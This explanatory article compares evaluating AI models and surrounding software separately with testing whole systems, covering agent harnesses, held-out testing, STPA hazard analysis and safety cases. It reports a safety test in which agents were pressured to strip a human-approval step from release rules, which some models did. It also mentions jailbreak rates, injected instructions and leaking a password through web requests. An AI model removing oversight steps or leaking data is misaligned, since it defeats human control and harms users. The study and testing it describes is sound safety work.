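# Evaluating models and software separately in AI systems, and the hazards that arise when they are combined

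## Models, software and systems, and how each is tested

A product built on artificial intelligence (AI) has two kinds of parts. One is a model, a network of numbers that a developer has adjusted on data until it turns inputs into useful outputs. The other is ordinary software, which people write line by line. This software gathers the model's inputs, runs the model and acts on its outputs. Self-driving cars, chatbots and programs that read medical scans all have both. Different people usually build and test each kind. Data scientists measure how often a model is right, while software engineers check whether code does what its specification requires.

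A model can do well on its own tests and the software around it can pass all of its own, yet the two together can still wipe a company's database. Engineers disagree about how to address this. Some would keep evaluating the parts separately but do it better, while others accept only tests of the assembled product. Others want each part to come with a contract stating what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Still others would rather build software that limits the damage a model can do when it is wrong. Their vocabulary comes from software testing, machine learning and safety engineering, and the same word can mean different things in each field.

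### The parts of a coding assistant

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding assistants. A programmer might ask one to fix a login page that accepts empty passwords. The assistant reads the project's files, edits some of them, runs the project's tests and reports back.

The *model* at the centre of the system is a trained network whose numbers, or weights, are fixed. It takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for each token that might come next. The *inference software* runs the network on particular hardware. It controls details such as the precision of the arithmetic and the rule for choosing a token from those probabilities, and it repeats the process until the output is complete. The output is only text, so a model cannot open a file on its own.

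The *harness*, which many sources call a scaffold, is the software that connects the model to its tools. It combines the programmer's request with standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions and a list of tools, and passes all of this to the model. If the model's output includes tool calls, the harness checks them against its permissions, runs them if they are allowed, and adds the results to the model's next input. The term *agent* usually means a model in a harness that lets it act this way over many steps.

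*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety tests for agents doing office work, lists the main features of several commercial harnesses. Claude Code can read and write files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and use external tools. It keeps project instructions and memories between sessions, and checks permissions before acting. Codex can also search the web and delegate tasks to other agents running in parallel. Its user can limit it to reading, let it write inside one workspace, or give it full access.

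Bisconti and colleagues describe an evaluated agent with three letters:

$$S = (M, H, E)$$

$M$ is the model, $H$ the harness and $E$ the environment, meaning whatever the agent's actions can change. For the coding assistant, $E$ includes the programmer's files. At step $t$ the environment has a state $s_t$. The harness builds an observation $o_t$ from that state and the history so far. The model returns text, sometimes with an action request $a_t$. The harness checks the request and executes it if it is allowed, which may move the environment to a new state $s_{t+1}$. Then the loop repeats. The harness determines which observations and actions are possible, so the same model can carry different risks in different harnesses. For example, a model cannot damage a file if the harness gives it no permission to write.

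The notation has no letter for inference software, but a tester needs that software to run the weights. A score for $M$ is therefore, in practice, a score for $M$ under a particular combination of hardware, numerical precision and rule for picking tokens.

The *system* is the model, all the software around it and any equipment it controls, as deployed in a given setting. In a *model-level evaluation*, the tester gives the model chosen inputs and grades its outputs, without the software and setting in which people will use it. In a *system-level evaluation*, the tester runs the whole system, in its real setting or a simulated one, and grades the outcome.

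What an agent says may not match the outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, gives the example of an agent that says at the end of a conversation that it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. In one scenario built by Bisconti and colleagues, the agent maintains a file of rules for releasing new models. The simulated user starts with harmless edits, such as raising a minimum test coverage from 80% to 90%, then mentions a deadline, and then asks the agent to weaken or remove the step at which a person approves each release. The grader sees the file before and after but not the agent's reply, so the agent gets no credit for a polite refusal if it has removed the approval step.

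Good safety results also need careful interpretation, because an agent that never does anything will have a perfect safety record. Bisconti and colleagues distinguish a *capability failure*, in which the agent cannot operate in the environment (it calls the wrong tool, or writes an invalid file), from a *safety failure*, in which it can operate there and does something dangerous. GPT-5.3 Codex made the unsafe change in 23.1% of cases in the researchers' own harness and 3.8% in OpenAI's, but it rarely made the harmless changes in OpenAI's harness either.

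### Testing software against a specification

Kästner (2025), in the textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, explains software testing with a function that takes a date and returns the next one. Its specification requires the correct next day in the Gregorian calendar for every valid date. A wrong answer for even one date is a bug, whether or not the developers decide it is too expensive to fix, and no one would evaluate the function just by reporting that it is 99% accurate.

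Engineers run such tests at several scales. A *unit test* checks one small piece of code, such as the coding assistant's function for deciding whether a file lies inside the project folder. An *integration test* runs several pieces together. It might send the harness a request to delete a file outside the folder, then check that the harness reads the request correctly, blocks it and reports the refusal in the model's next input. A *system test* runs the whole assistant, from the typed request to the edited file. When customers or users do the system testing, engineers call it acceptance testing.

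Unit tests are the easiest to automate, and most developers put most of their effort into them. An engineer can test a harness without paying for a model, or see how it handles bad model outputs, by replacing the model with a *stub*, a few lines of code that return prewritten outputs. The results then apply only to those outputs.

Passing every test does not prove that software is correct, because testers can try only some of the possible inputs. A program can also match its specification without meeting the customer's need. For example, the date function could pass all its tests and still be useless to a customer who wanted dates in the Hebrew calendar. Engineers call checking against the specification *verification*, and checking against the actual need *validation*.

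### Testing models on held-out examples

No one can write the same kind of specification for a model that detects cancer in X-ray images. Developers use machine learning largely because they cannot state the rule, so they rely on examples instead. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that data specify what a learned component should do, and that this specification is always incomplete because no one can collect data for every possible input.

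The standard test uses examples that the developer kept out of training. The developer divides the data into three sets: a training set that the model learns from, a validation set for comparing versions and adjusting settings, and a test set that stays untouched until the end. Ideally, the test set is used only once, because a developer who keeps choosing whatever scores best on some set of examples will end up with a model that suits those examples in particular. The test result is an average, such as the share of test images that the model classifies correctly. Kästner says that one wrong prediction is no reason to reject a model, and he advises against talking about "model bugs" at all. He wants evaluators to ask whether the model fits its purpose, given that it will sometimes be wrong.

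Average accuracy can mislead when the condition being tested for is rare. If 1 patient in 2,000 has cancer, a model that always answers "no cancer" is right more than 99.9% of the time but misses every case. Evaluators therefore also report *recall*, the share of real cases that the model finds, and *precision*, the share of its alarms that are real. A held-out score applies only to data like the test data, so a model that does well on one hospital's scans may do worse at a hospital with different machines and patients.

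Language models add a complication, because the same request can produce a different output each time. Testers run each task repeatedly, and Anthropic distinguishes two ways of counting. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, which testers write pass@$k$, and the chance that all $k$ succeed, pass^$k$, are

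$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

With $p = 0.75$ and three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%, and the chance that all three succeed is about 42%. With ten attempts, the chance that all succeed falls to about 6%. The same arithmetic applies to rare bad outputs. If an assistant issues a destructive command in one session out of a thousand, the chance of at least one such command in a thousand sessions is about 63%, even though the assistant would look excellent in a table of average scores.

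Tests of coding assistants combine the two traditions. Testers commonly run unit tests on the code the agent wrote, so each attempt passes or fails as software does. They then average the results over many tasks, as they would for a model. In its guide, Anthropic points out that a score for an "agent" measures the model and the harness working together. It also distinguishes the agent's harness from the *evaluation harness*, the separate software that sets up the tasks, records the attempts and grades them.

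A drop in the combined score does not show what caused it. The model may have guessed at an unclear request, skipped the tests before submitting its work, or invented a command option. To find the cause, Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends narrower tests of particular behaviours, which it likens to integration tests for the harness.

### Reliability, safety and hazards

*Reliability* is how consistently a part does what its specification says. Models lack a proper specification, so engineers usually use the error rate on test data as a proxy for reliability. Safety concerns harm, and a more reliable design can be less safe. Kästner's chapter *Safety* uses the example of a tank of flammable gas, taken from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure may be much higher and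 the explosion worse. A tank with thin walls and a valve that releases gas at a set pressure can be safer than the thick-walled tank.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013), a set of training slides on a method for finding hazards, defines it more strictly as a state that will lead to a loss when it meets "a particular set of worst-case environment conditions". Under either definition, the hazard exists before any harm occurs. A delivery robot that is moving too fast while its model fails to recognise pedestrians is in a hazardous state even on an empty pavement. A coding assistant that has the password to a live customer database and can run any command without approval is also in a hazardous state, even if it has never accessed the database.

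An *interaction hazard* arises from how parts work together, even when each part meets its own requirements. Kästner describes a building with a fire-control system from one company and a flood-control system from another. Both systems work as intended, but when a fire sets off the sprinklers, the flood-control system detects water on the floor and shuts off the supply.

According to Leveson and Thomas (2018) in *STPA Handbook*, the Mars Polar Lander was lost in a similar way in 1999. Sensors on the spacecraft's legs were meant to signal touchdown so that software could cut the engines at once. Unfolding the legs produced false signals. Engineers expected this noise, but the software's requirements did not mention it, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running yet. Its programmers had it start early to spread the load on the processor. The software registered the noise as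 a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

Whether a test can reveal such a problem depends partly on whether the system's outputs affect its later inputs. A test is *closed-loop* if they do, as in driving, where turning the wheel changes the next camera image, and *open-loop* if they don't. A test of the whole system can still be open-loop. In Kästner's example of an automatic train door, engineers can play recorded sensor data into the complete door system, but the recording stays the same whether or not the door closes, so the test leaves out everything that follows from closing it. Testing those effects requires a simulation, a mock-up or a real train. A coding assistant working in a live copy of a project is in a closed loop, because it can read the edits it made in earlier steps.

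Developers who have to justify deploying a system may collect their evidence in an *assurance case*, or safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument breaks one main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For the coding assistant, the main claim might be that it will not change a live database without a person's consent. One smaller claim could be that the harness asks before running any such command, with unit tests as evidence. Another could be that the model describes its commands accurately in those requests, with a held-out score as evidence. A reviewer then has to judge each piece of evidence, and also whether the smaller claims together establish the main one. Critics of the format worry about that second judgment, because reviewers may accept the evidence in front of them without looking for hazards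 that no one listed, and readers may mistake the finished argument for a proof.

### What two passes are worth

Separate passes for the model $M$ and the harness $H$ may not show how the two will behave together in $E$, because the inputs to each can differ from those used in testing. A pass for $M$ normally means that its average score was high enough on inputs an evaluator selected. A pass for $H$ means that every test succeeded, often with model outputs that an engineer made up. When the assistant is in use, the harness receives the model's actual outputs, and the model receives inputs from the harness and from files that both have already changed.

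Studying the parts is enough for some properties, such as a machine's weight, which is the sum of the weights of its pieces. Leveson and Thomas list the conditions under which this approach works. The parts must operate independently and act the same alone as they do in the whole. There must be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions. It must also be possible to examine the interactions two at a time and then combine the results. People disagree about how far AI systems meet these conditions, and how far engineers can build them to do so.

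## The case for evaluating models and software separately

Separate evaluation can be worth doing even when a system does not fully meet those conditions, as long as some important properties belong mainly to one part and testing that part takes much less work than testing every product that contains it.

Evaluating models and software separately is common. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined the code of 157 open-source agents and found ordinary software tests in 137 of them. Only 78 had a benchmark, a set of adversarial prompts or any other check of the model's behavior. The rest presumably rely on the model's supplier to test it.

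### One model in many products

A company that trains a general-purpose model cannot test it in every product, because most of those products belong to other people and many do not exist yet. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or on trial. Those systems covered 26 fields, including banking and healthcare. Of the 20 teams also interviewed in depth, 17 used closed models from outside suppliers and 14 used models without further training. So a few models run inside many harnesses that the model developers never see, and a fault in one model can appear in every harness that uses it.

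Safety engineers usually prefer to study a part in the machine it will go into, but they sometimes analyse one before they know its final use. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, allows this and calls such a part a "safety element out of context". *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how hard this was for an electric car motor. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, fit one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. The analysis had to cover every layout, which took more work than analysing one actual car. Engineers can at least list the layouts for a motor, but nobody can list all the uses of a language model, so its developer has to measure something that does not depend on the use.

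McDermid and colleagues call this *upstream* safety. The developer examines what the model can do, whatever the application. The version of Google DeepMind's safety framework that they examined set thresholds for a model's ability to do four things: acquire resources to run more copies of itself, help create biological threats, automate cyberattacks, and speed up AI research. Testers run the model on benchmarks and attack it to find weaknesses, and the developer then retrains it or adds safeguards.

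*Downstream* safety is the older discipline. Engineers begin with a particular use, list its hazards, trace what could cause each one, and design controls. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot, which needs different analyses in a care home and a factory even if it runs the same model. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people most at risk are maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near.

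An upstream score cannot replace either of them. In a developer's tests, attempts to talk a model out of its safety training ("jailbreaks") may succeed tens of percent of the time, whereas downstream engineers may aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. McDermid and colleagues point out that such a jailbreak rate sounds intolerable but may be tolerable, depending on what the model is for.

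They would like upstream results to feed into downstream analysis. If upstream testing shows that a model gets worse on inputs unlike its training data, an engineer working on a self-driving car could ask whether German road signs differ enough from French ones to cause a dangerous mistake. They say that translating general weaknesses into specific hazards is still a research problem. But informing this analysis is a more defensible role for model-level evaluation than judging safety, since people who know the model can describe its weaknesses and leave those who know the road to work out which ones matter.

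### Dangers that go wherever the weights go

In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* criticised the assumption that safety is a property of models. Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, responded that May with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He argued that it sometimes makes sense to improve safety by changing the model, and sometimes by changing the system or the setting. In his view, choosing well takes judgment about the case at hand, and a blanket rule against either kind of intervention is unhelpful.

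The claim is most convincing for knowledge that would be dangerous in almost any setting. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the company that built it can add a filter to its harness to block such answers. But if someone steals the weights, or the company publishes them, others can run the model without the filter. This is why Google DeepMind's framework, as McDermid and colleagues describe it, includes security measures against the theft of weights. Keeping the knowledge out of the weights would make the model safer in every harness, and only a test of the model could establish that.

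A coding assistant that deletes a live database is a different case, because plenty of legitimate work involves deleting data and a developer would not want a model that cannot write the command. It makes more sense to intervene in the harness, which can block the command on a live database. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) also covers both the model and the software around it. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most capable models.

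How much can a model test prove about dangerous knowledge? One success is enough to show that the ability is there. Showing that it is absent is much harder, because the claim covers every harness that someone could realistically build:

$$\text{for every realistic } H:\quad r(M,H) < \tau$$

Here $r(M,H)$ is the risk when model $M$ runs in harness $H$, and $\tau$ is the highest acceptable risk. Writers on safety cases call this an *inability* argument. If it holds, the developer needs no further controls for that danger. But testers try only a few harnesses, and they may miss a danger because they lack skill. McDermid and colleagues note that the argument therefore also depends on assessing the testers, and they question how strong it can be when nobody fully understands the model.

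### Comparison, diagnosis and cost

Someone choosing between two models needs scores from the same tasks under the same conditions, which tests of finished products rarely provide. A hospital's results with one model and a bank's results with another, for example, are little help in judging which model is better. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no benchmark for their product and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and trials that compared versions on live users. The other five had built their own benchmarks, but these were too specific to reuse easily elsewhere.

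Testing parts separately also helps locate faults. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on existing language models. Many could collect evidence that their product was performing badly but could not use it to improve the product. They did not know whether the fault lay in the prompt, the model, or the retrieval step, which looks up documents for the model to use. A separate test of retrieval would at least show whether the right document had reached the model. If it had, the team could stop working on retrieval.

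*AlphaEval* (2026), a set of agent tasks drawn from companies' real work, includes a survey of 27 AI product companies. Of these, 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their products, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. Better model benchmarks might not help them. Van der Maden and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners called standard benchmarks "useless" for their purposes. A general score can help a company decide which models to try, but the company still has to test whether they do its particular task correctly, such as summarising patients' notes.

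The argument from cost is simpler. Suppose a company is considering $n$ models. A model-level test costs $c$ per model, a full test in the product costs $C$, and a fraction $q$ of the models pass the first test. Screening them first costs $nc + qnC$ instead of $nC$, so it saves money when

$$c < (1-q)\,C.$$

If the screen costs a tenth as much as the full test, it saves money once it eliminates more than a tenth of the candidates. The saving is worthwhile only if those candidates would also have done badly in the product. Passing the screen qualifies a model only for the next test.

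Full tests can be expensive. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed spent months collecting and labelling data for theirs. One team's agent handles insurance approvals, and its mistakes are discovered only later, when someone loses money or a patient waits too long. By contrast, *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that 2,000 attempts at standard programming tasks cost about $1,600, or 80 cents each.

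Testing early also helps when the danger lies in the model itself. Google DeepMind's evaluations are meant to warn researchers before a model reaches one of the company's thresholds, so that they have time to develop safeguards. Researchers cannot get that warning from a test that requires a finished product.

### How teams divide the work

Separate evaluation also follows from the way companies organise themselves. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021), Nahar, Lewis and two colleagues interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations, before chatbots made language models a common component. At 18 of them, one team built and ran the model, and usually gave the product team an interface through which its software could request predictions. Thirteen organisations built the model before the product, so they initially had no whole system to test.

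Evaluating models and software separately lets specialists do what they are good at. One data scientist, recalling a project manager who wanted to claim that a product would produce no false positives, said "that's not gonna work". Software engineers who took on machine learning without training sometimes copied code they did not understand. The model teams almost always measured accuracy.

Several people on model teams said their responsibility ended once they had delivered a model and measured its accuracy. At several organisations the product team had no plan for testing the assembled product either, and tested it haphazardly if at all. Some companies passed the job to a quality-assurance department with no experience of machine learning. In one case, the model and product teams had made different assumptions about the model's inputs, and discovered this late in the project after a lot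 of back and forth. Data scientists and engineers also misunderstood each other because data scientists used "performance" to mean accuracy and engineers used it to mean speed. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data from their products in use.

A defender of separate evaluation can fairly reply that these are failures of management. Nobody was responsible for testing the combination, and a company can fix that without abandoning its other tests. Nahar and Lewis similarly recommend that the product team take responsibility for the whole system and plan its tests with the teams that build and run the model. Busquim et al. (2024), in *On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists*, review other research in which poor communication between the two groups delayed products, so the problem was not limited to these 28 organisations.

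In a later study, *The Product Beyond the Model* (2023), Nahar, Zhang and colleagues found 262 open-source products that use machine learning and studied 30 closely. They saw little sign that model and software work were done by separate groups. Of the 92 main contributors whose backgrounds they could identify, 74 were software engineers, and people of either background commonly worked on both kinds of code. Yet 23 of the 30 products had ordinary software tests, while only 8 had tests of the model and 2 checked their data. Having the same people work on both parts evidently does not guarantee that anyone tests the model. Model tests may have been rare partly because about half the products used other people's models, and developers may also have run tests that they did not publish.

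The same study gives a reason to doubt that the model is always a detachable part. In 12 of the 30 products, developers changed machine-learning code and other code together more often than expected by chance. One speech-recognition product had a training script that directly updated a button on the screen, so redesigning the button meant editing the script, and developers could not test the two independently for long.

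Today, one company often supplies the language model and another builds the software that uses it, and the product team may know little about how the supplier tested the model. The team's own testing may also be limited. Van der Maden and colleagues summarise a study of Microsoft teams that were adding language models to software, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. The teams did about three-quarters of their testing by hand, and only 36% had proper evaluation mechanisms.

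### No model runs without software

The main objection to evaluating models and software separately is that nobody has ever tested a model on its own. Even a multiple-choice quiz needs a prompt template (the fixed text around each question), a rule for choosing tokens, and a script to score the answers. If the script checks for "B" and the model outputs "(B)", a correct answer may score zero. On this view, a "model-level evaluation" really tests a small and rather artificial system.

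Defenders can accept the point and standardise the software. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, for example, the researchers ran every model in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness, and scored the results with the official program for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. They published the exact model names, prompts, token-selection settings and run limits. Some differences remained. The new runs all used version 1.17.2 of the harness, but the older public results used for comparison came from three versions. Requests to GPT and Gemini went through an intermediary, while those to Kimi and DeepSeek went straight to their developers. These differences may not have affected the results, and others can check because the researchers recorded them.

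A little algebra shows what standardising achieves. Write the score of model $M$ in harness $H$ as

$$s(M,H) = \mu + a_M + b_H + c_{MH}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all models and harnesses, $a_M$ is how far the model is above or below average, and $b_H$ is the same for the harness. The last term, $c_{MH}$, is whatever is left over because this model suits this harness unusually well or badly. If two models run in the same standard harness $H_0$, the difference between their scores is

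$$s(M_1,H_0)-s(M_2,H_0) = (a_{M_1}-a_{M_2}) + (c_{M_1H_0}-c_{M_2H_0}).$$

The harness's contribution, $b_{H_0}$, has cancelled out, which makes the comparison fair. But the $c$ terms remain, and they may be quite different in a company's own harness. For example, one model might beat another by 80 to 75 in the standard harness and lose by 70 to 78 in a product whose engineers had spent a year adapting it to the second model. Both results would be correct. No test in a single harness can separate $c$ from $a$, however carefully the testers control it.

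A plain standard harness suits a buyer who wants a fair comparison, but a tester looking for dangerous abilities should use the strongest harness available, because an attacker would.

Standardising also means that the benchmark never runs the product's own code, including the code that reads the model's output and acts on it. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined this output-handling code in ten widely used agents, where it made up about a fifth of all lines. On average, the developers' tests ran only 44% of those lines, but the figure varied widely and was 93% in Kimi Code and 5% in RD-Agent. The tests ran only 49% of lines across the projects as a whole, so developers were not neglecting this code in particular. When the researchers planted small faults in the output-handling code, the tests caught 34% of them.

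Xiong and colleagues also offer some evidence that testing parts separately can be done better. They built a program that writes tests for this code and sets up the data and earlier steps that the harness requires. It found 122 bugs in current versions of the agents, of which 88 were previously unknown. On a collection of 250 past bugs, it caught 43, far more than the 2 caught by the best existing tool, but missed the other 207.

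Hostile inputs are another gap. A web page or document can contain text meant to redirect an agent, and whether this causes harm depends on what the harness passes to the model and which actions it then allows. Dai and colleagues found security or safety tests in 95 of their 157 projects, such as checks that an agent cannot open a forbidden website. Only 8 tested with injected instructions or similar attacks.

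Model upgrades can expose a mismatch that neither supplier nor customer has tested for. Pan and colleagues describe a team that keeps old models running alongside new ones because a newer model can break its workflow. The team's prompts, harness and evaluations depend on how the old models behave. A standard benchmark could correctly rank the newer model higher without revealing this risk.

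## The case that safety can be judged only for the whole system

Nobody can find a mismatch between a new model and an old harness by examining either one alone. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the same is true of safety in general, which she calls "a system property, not a component property" in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). Kästner applies the idea to machine learning in his chapter *Safety*. He argues that a model by itself cannot be unsafe because it harms people only through the machinery it controls or through what someone does after reading its output.

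### Why reliable parts are not enough

The thick-walled gas tank was more reliable than the thin-walled one but could be less safe. Leveson's *Safety-III* (2026) compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is far more dangerous in the mall. "Safety depends on context, while reliability does not," she writes. Even a complete inspection of the gun would not show whether it was safe to fire.

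Leveson calls safety an *emergent* property, one that appears only when parts interact. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with air traffic. If every airline chose its own routes and landing times, their flights could all arrive over Chicago at five in the afternoon, even if each airline ran its own flights competently. Air traffic controllers prevent this by keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart. Leveson's theory treats every accident as a failure to enforce a constraint of this sort, whether by a program, a valve, a training course or a regulator.

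Some of this is true by definition. If harm always depends on the surroundings, no part is dangerous alone, but a warning label on a bottle of cyanide is still useful. The more practical claim is that tests of the parts leave out so much that engineers should begin their analysis elsewhere. *Engineering a Safer World* supports this claim with accidents such as the capsizing of a ferry near Zeebrugge, which killed 193 people. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour and the timetable each acted reasonably on the information they had, but none of them knew how their decisions affected the others'. These examples show that such accidents happen, but not how common they are.

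Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the theory to AI. He objects that research on AI safety has concentrated on the model's objective, data and parameters. In one of his examples, the developers of crime-prediction software can adjust the model until its outputs pass a test for bias. But if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will make more arrests there, and developers may later retrain the model on those arrests. The bias then returns through a feedback loop that no test of the original model covers.

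Dobbe sets four conditions for whatever controls a process, whether a program, a person or both: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of its behavior. He uses them to examine the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk-scoring system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The system used illegitimate inputs and did not account for how an accusation would affect a family. A more accurate score would have meant fewer false accusations, but Dobbe would also have required a proper way for families to dispute the verdict, which no improvement to the model could provide.

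There is some evidence that companies overlook parts of the system outside the model. Dobbe and Wolters (2024), in *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, asked people in the financial industry to draw the steps they follow to build and run models. The resulting map runs from experiments through deployment to monitoring. It concentrates on the model and technical measurements of it, and includes little about the people who act on its outputs. The evidence is limited because all the companies relied on one outside firm for these practices and the study dates from late 2021 and early 2022.

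### Analysing a car that brakes for pedestrians

Leveson's method for finding hazards is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Engineers do it on paper and can start before they have anything to test. *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA* (Sharma, Flores and colleagues, 2019) applies it to the automatic emergency braking (AEB) of a driverless car. The analysis assumes that the braking system already has predictions of where nearby objects are going. A braking system might instead have to rely on a camera and a trained model that marks the pedestrians in each image.

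The analysts first list the *losses*, meaning outcomes that the people involved refuse to accept, such as injury to a passenger or to someone on the road. They then list the hazards that could lead to those losses. Sharma and colleagues include the car getting too close to something ahead and braking hard enough to hurt the people inside. A detector missing a pedestrian is one possible cause of the first hazard, not a hazard itself, and an analyst who starts from it may overlook other causes, such as worn tyres. The analysts turn each hazard into a constraint that rules it out, for example that the car must keep a minimum distance from pedestrians.

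The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of what commands what. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. The braking controller sends a command to the brakes, which slow the car. The camera and detector are on the feedback path and supply information for the controller's *process model*, its stored picture of the situation, such as "pedestrian ahead, 18 metres". A process model might be a few numbers in memory rather than a trained network. Drawing the diagram can expose a fault straight away, such as a controller that gets no feedback relevant to a decision it has to make.

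In the third step, the analysts ask when each command would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types of *unsafe control action*, which also apply to a coding assistant.

| Type | Braking controller | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the command is unsafe | Does not brake for a pedestrian at close range | Does not halt an update that is corrupting a database |
| Giving the command is unsafe | Brakes hard on an empty road with a lorry close behind | Deletes a table that customers are using |
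| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | Starts braking when the car can no longer stop in time | Deletes the old copy of the data before checking the new one |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Releases the brakes while the car is still rolling towards the pedestrian | Stops a transfer with half the records moved |

An entry on STPA's list describes the actual circumstances of an action and leaves out the reason for it. The entry stays on the list even when the design includes a backup, because the backup may not work and STPA deliberately considers the worst case.

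The fourth step is to work backwards from each entry to the ways it could happen. For example, the controller might not brake for a pedestrian ten metres away because it has lost power, because its rule for when to brake is wrong, or because false, late or missing feedback has made its process model wrong. The controller may also give the right command but the brakes respond too weakly. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) analyses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in this way, as a case of false feedback.

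Even correct feedback can mislead a controller. In an aircraft example from Leveson and Thomas, the reported wheel speed drops to zero for a moment while the anti-skid system is working. The controller concludes that the aircraft has stopped and does not brake. A test of the speed sensor might find no fault.

Sharma and colleagues made the fourth step almost mechanical. For each of the sensors, the controller, the brakes and the vehicle, they asked whether information could be missing, inadequate, incorrect or delayed, and whether the reason could be a forged signal, a failed component, unmet electrical requirements or a communication failure. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. None of the four reasons covers a detector that runs without any fault but misinterprets the image, although their notes do mention an image-processing fault. Anyone analyzing a system with a learned detector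 needs to add that as a fifth reason, and will probably spend most of the analysis on it.

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) adds detail to that fifth reason. It classifies a learned component's dangerous outputs by whether the developers expected the behaviour and whether the output was accurate. The accurate ones are easy to overlook, because a tester who counts only the model's errors will miss them. Suppose road workers have removed a lane marking but left a visible trace. A model may locate the trace precisely, and the car may then steer out of its lane. In another example, a drone has learned to avoid collisions by banking left, which works well in many situations. When it meets a light aircraft head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right, so the pilot turns into the drone's path.

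### How sound parts make an unsafe whole

Smith and colleagues leave interactions between components out of their scheme. Leveson and Thomas describe several cases in which interactions went wrong, and AI products can go wrong in similar ways.

A part's design may rely on an assumption that is false where the part is used. A car-hire company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and the ferry service came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. In the braking system, the detector might report a pedestrian's distance from the camera while the controller treats it as the distance from the bumper. The car would then be a metre or two closer to the pedestrian than the controller had calculated, even though each part met its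 own specification.

Information can also arrive late or get lost. At 50 kilometres per hour a car travels almost 14 metres a second, so if a detection arrives 0.3 seconds late, the car has moved about 4 metres further. A coding assistant can lose information when a session becomes too long for the model's input and the harness replaces the early messages with a summary. If the summary omits the programmer's opening instruction not to touch the live database, the model may break a rule it would otherwise have followed.

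Some faults go unnoticed because another part of the system compensates for them. When a detector misses a frame, tracking software can estimate where the pedestrian should be. This makes the braking smoother, but it also hides the detector's deterioration until a pedestrian turns round and the estimate continues in the old direction. Leveson and Thomas describe a navy pilot who, in a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the way, so the software substituted a live missile in a better position. Apparently nobody knew that the software could do this.

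Feedback can wear out a part that has nothing wrong with it. A flight simulator at the University of Graz used the same pedals as the real aircraft, but they often broke in the simulator. Its software left out the slight dip of a real aircraft's nose as it comes to a stop, so pilots pressed the brakes harder and for longer. Fixing the software was better than fitting stronger pedals, which would have hidden the problem. Users of AI products adapt too. A driver whose car has braked well for a month may watch the road less, which makes each miss more dangerous even if the detector's score has not changed.

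Abilities that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. Suppose an assistant can read private files and request web pages. Neither ability alone would let it leak a file's contents, but with both it can put a password from a file into the address of a page it requests. A reviewer who considers one tool at a time may approve both. With twenty tools, there are 190 pairs to check, and some dangers arise only when three tools are combined.

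### Two detectors with the same score

Suppose a detector finds pedestrians in 99% of the frames in which they appear. To avoid braking for shadows, the controller waits for five detections in a row, and it has 20 frames in which to get them. The detector's 99% score is not enough to determine how often the car will fail to brake.

Suppose first that the misses are independent, so that each frame has the same 1% chance of a miss whatever happened in the others. Let $p = 0.99$ and $q = 0.01$, and let $F_n$ be the chance that the first $n$ frames contain no run of five detections. Then $F_n = 1$ for $n$ below 5, $F_5 = 1 - p^5$, and from the sixth frame on

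$$F_n = F_{n-1} - q\,p^5 F_{n-6}.$$

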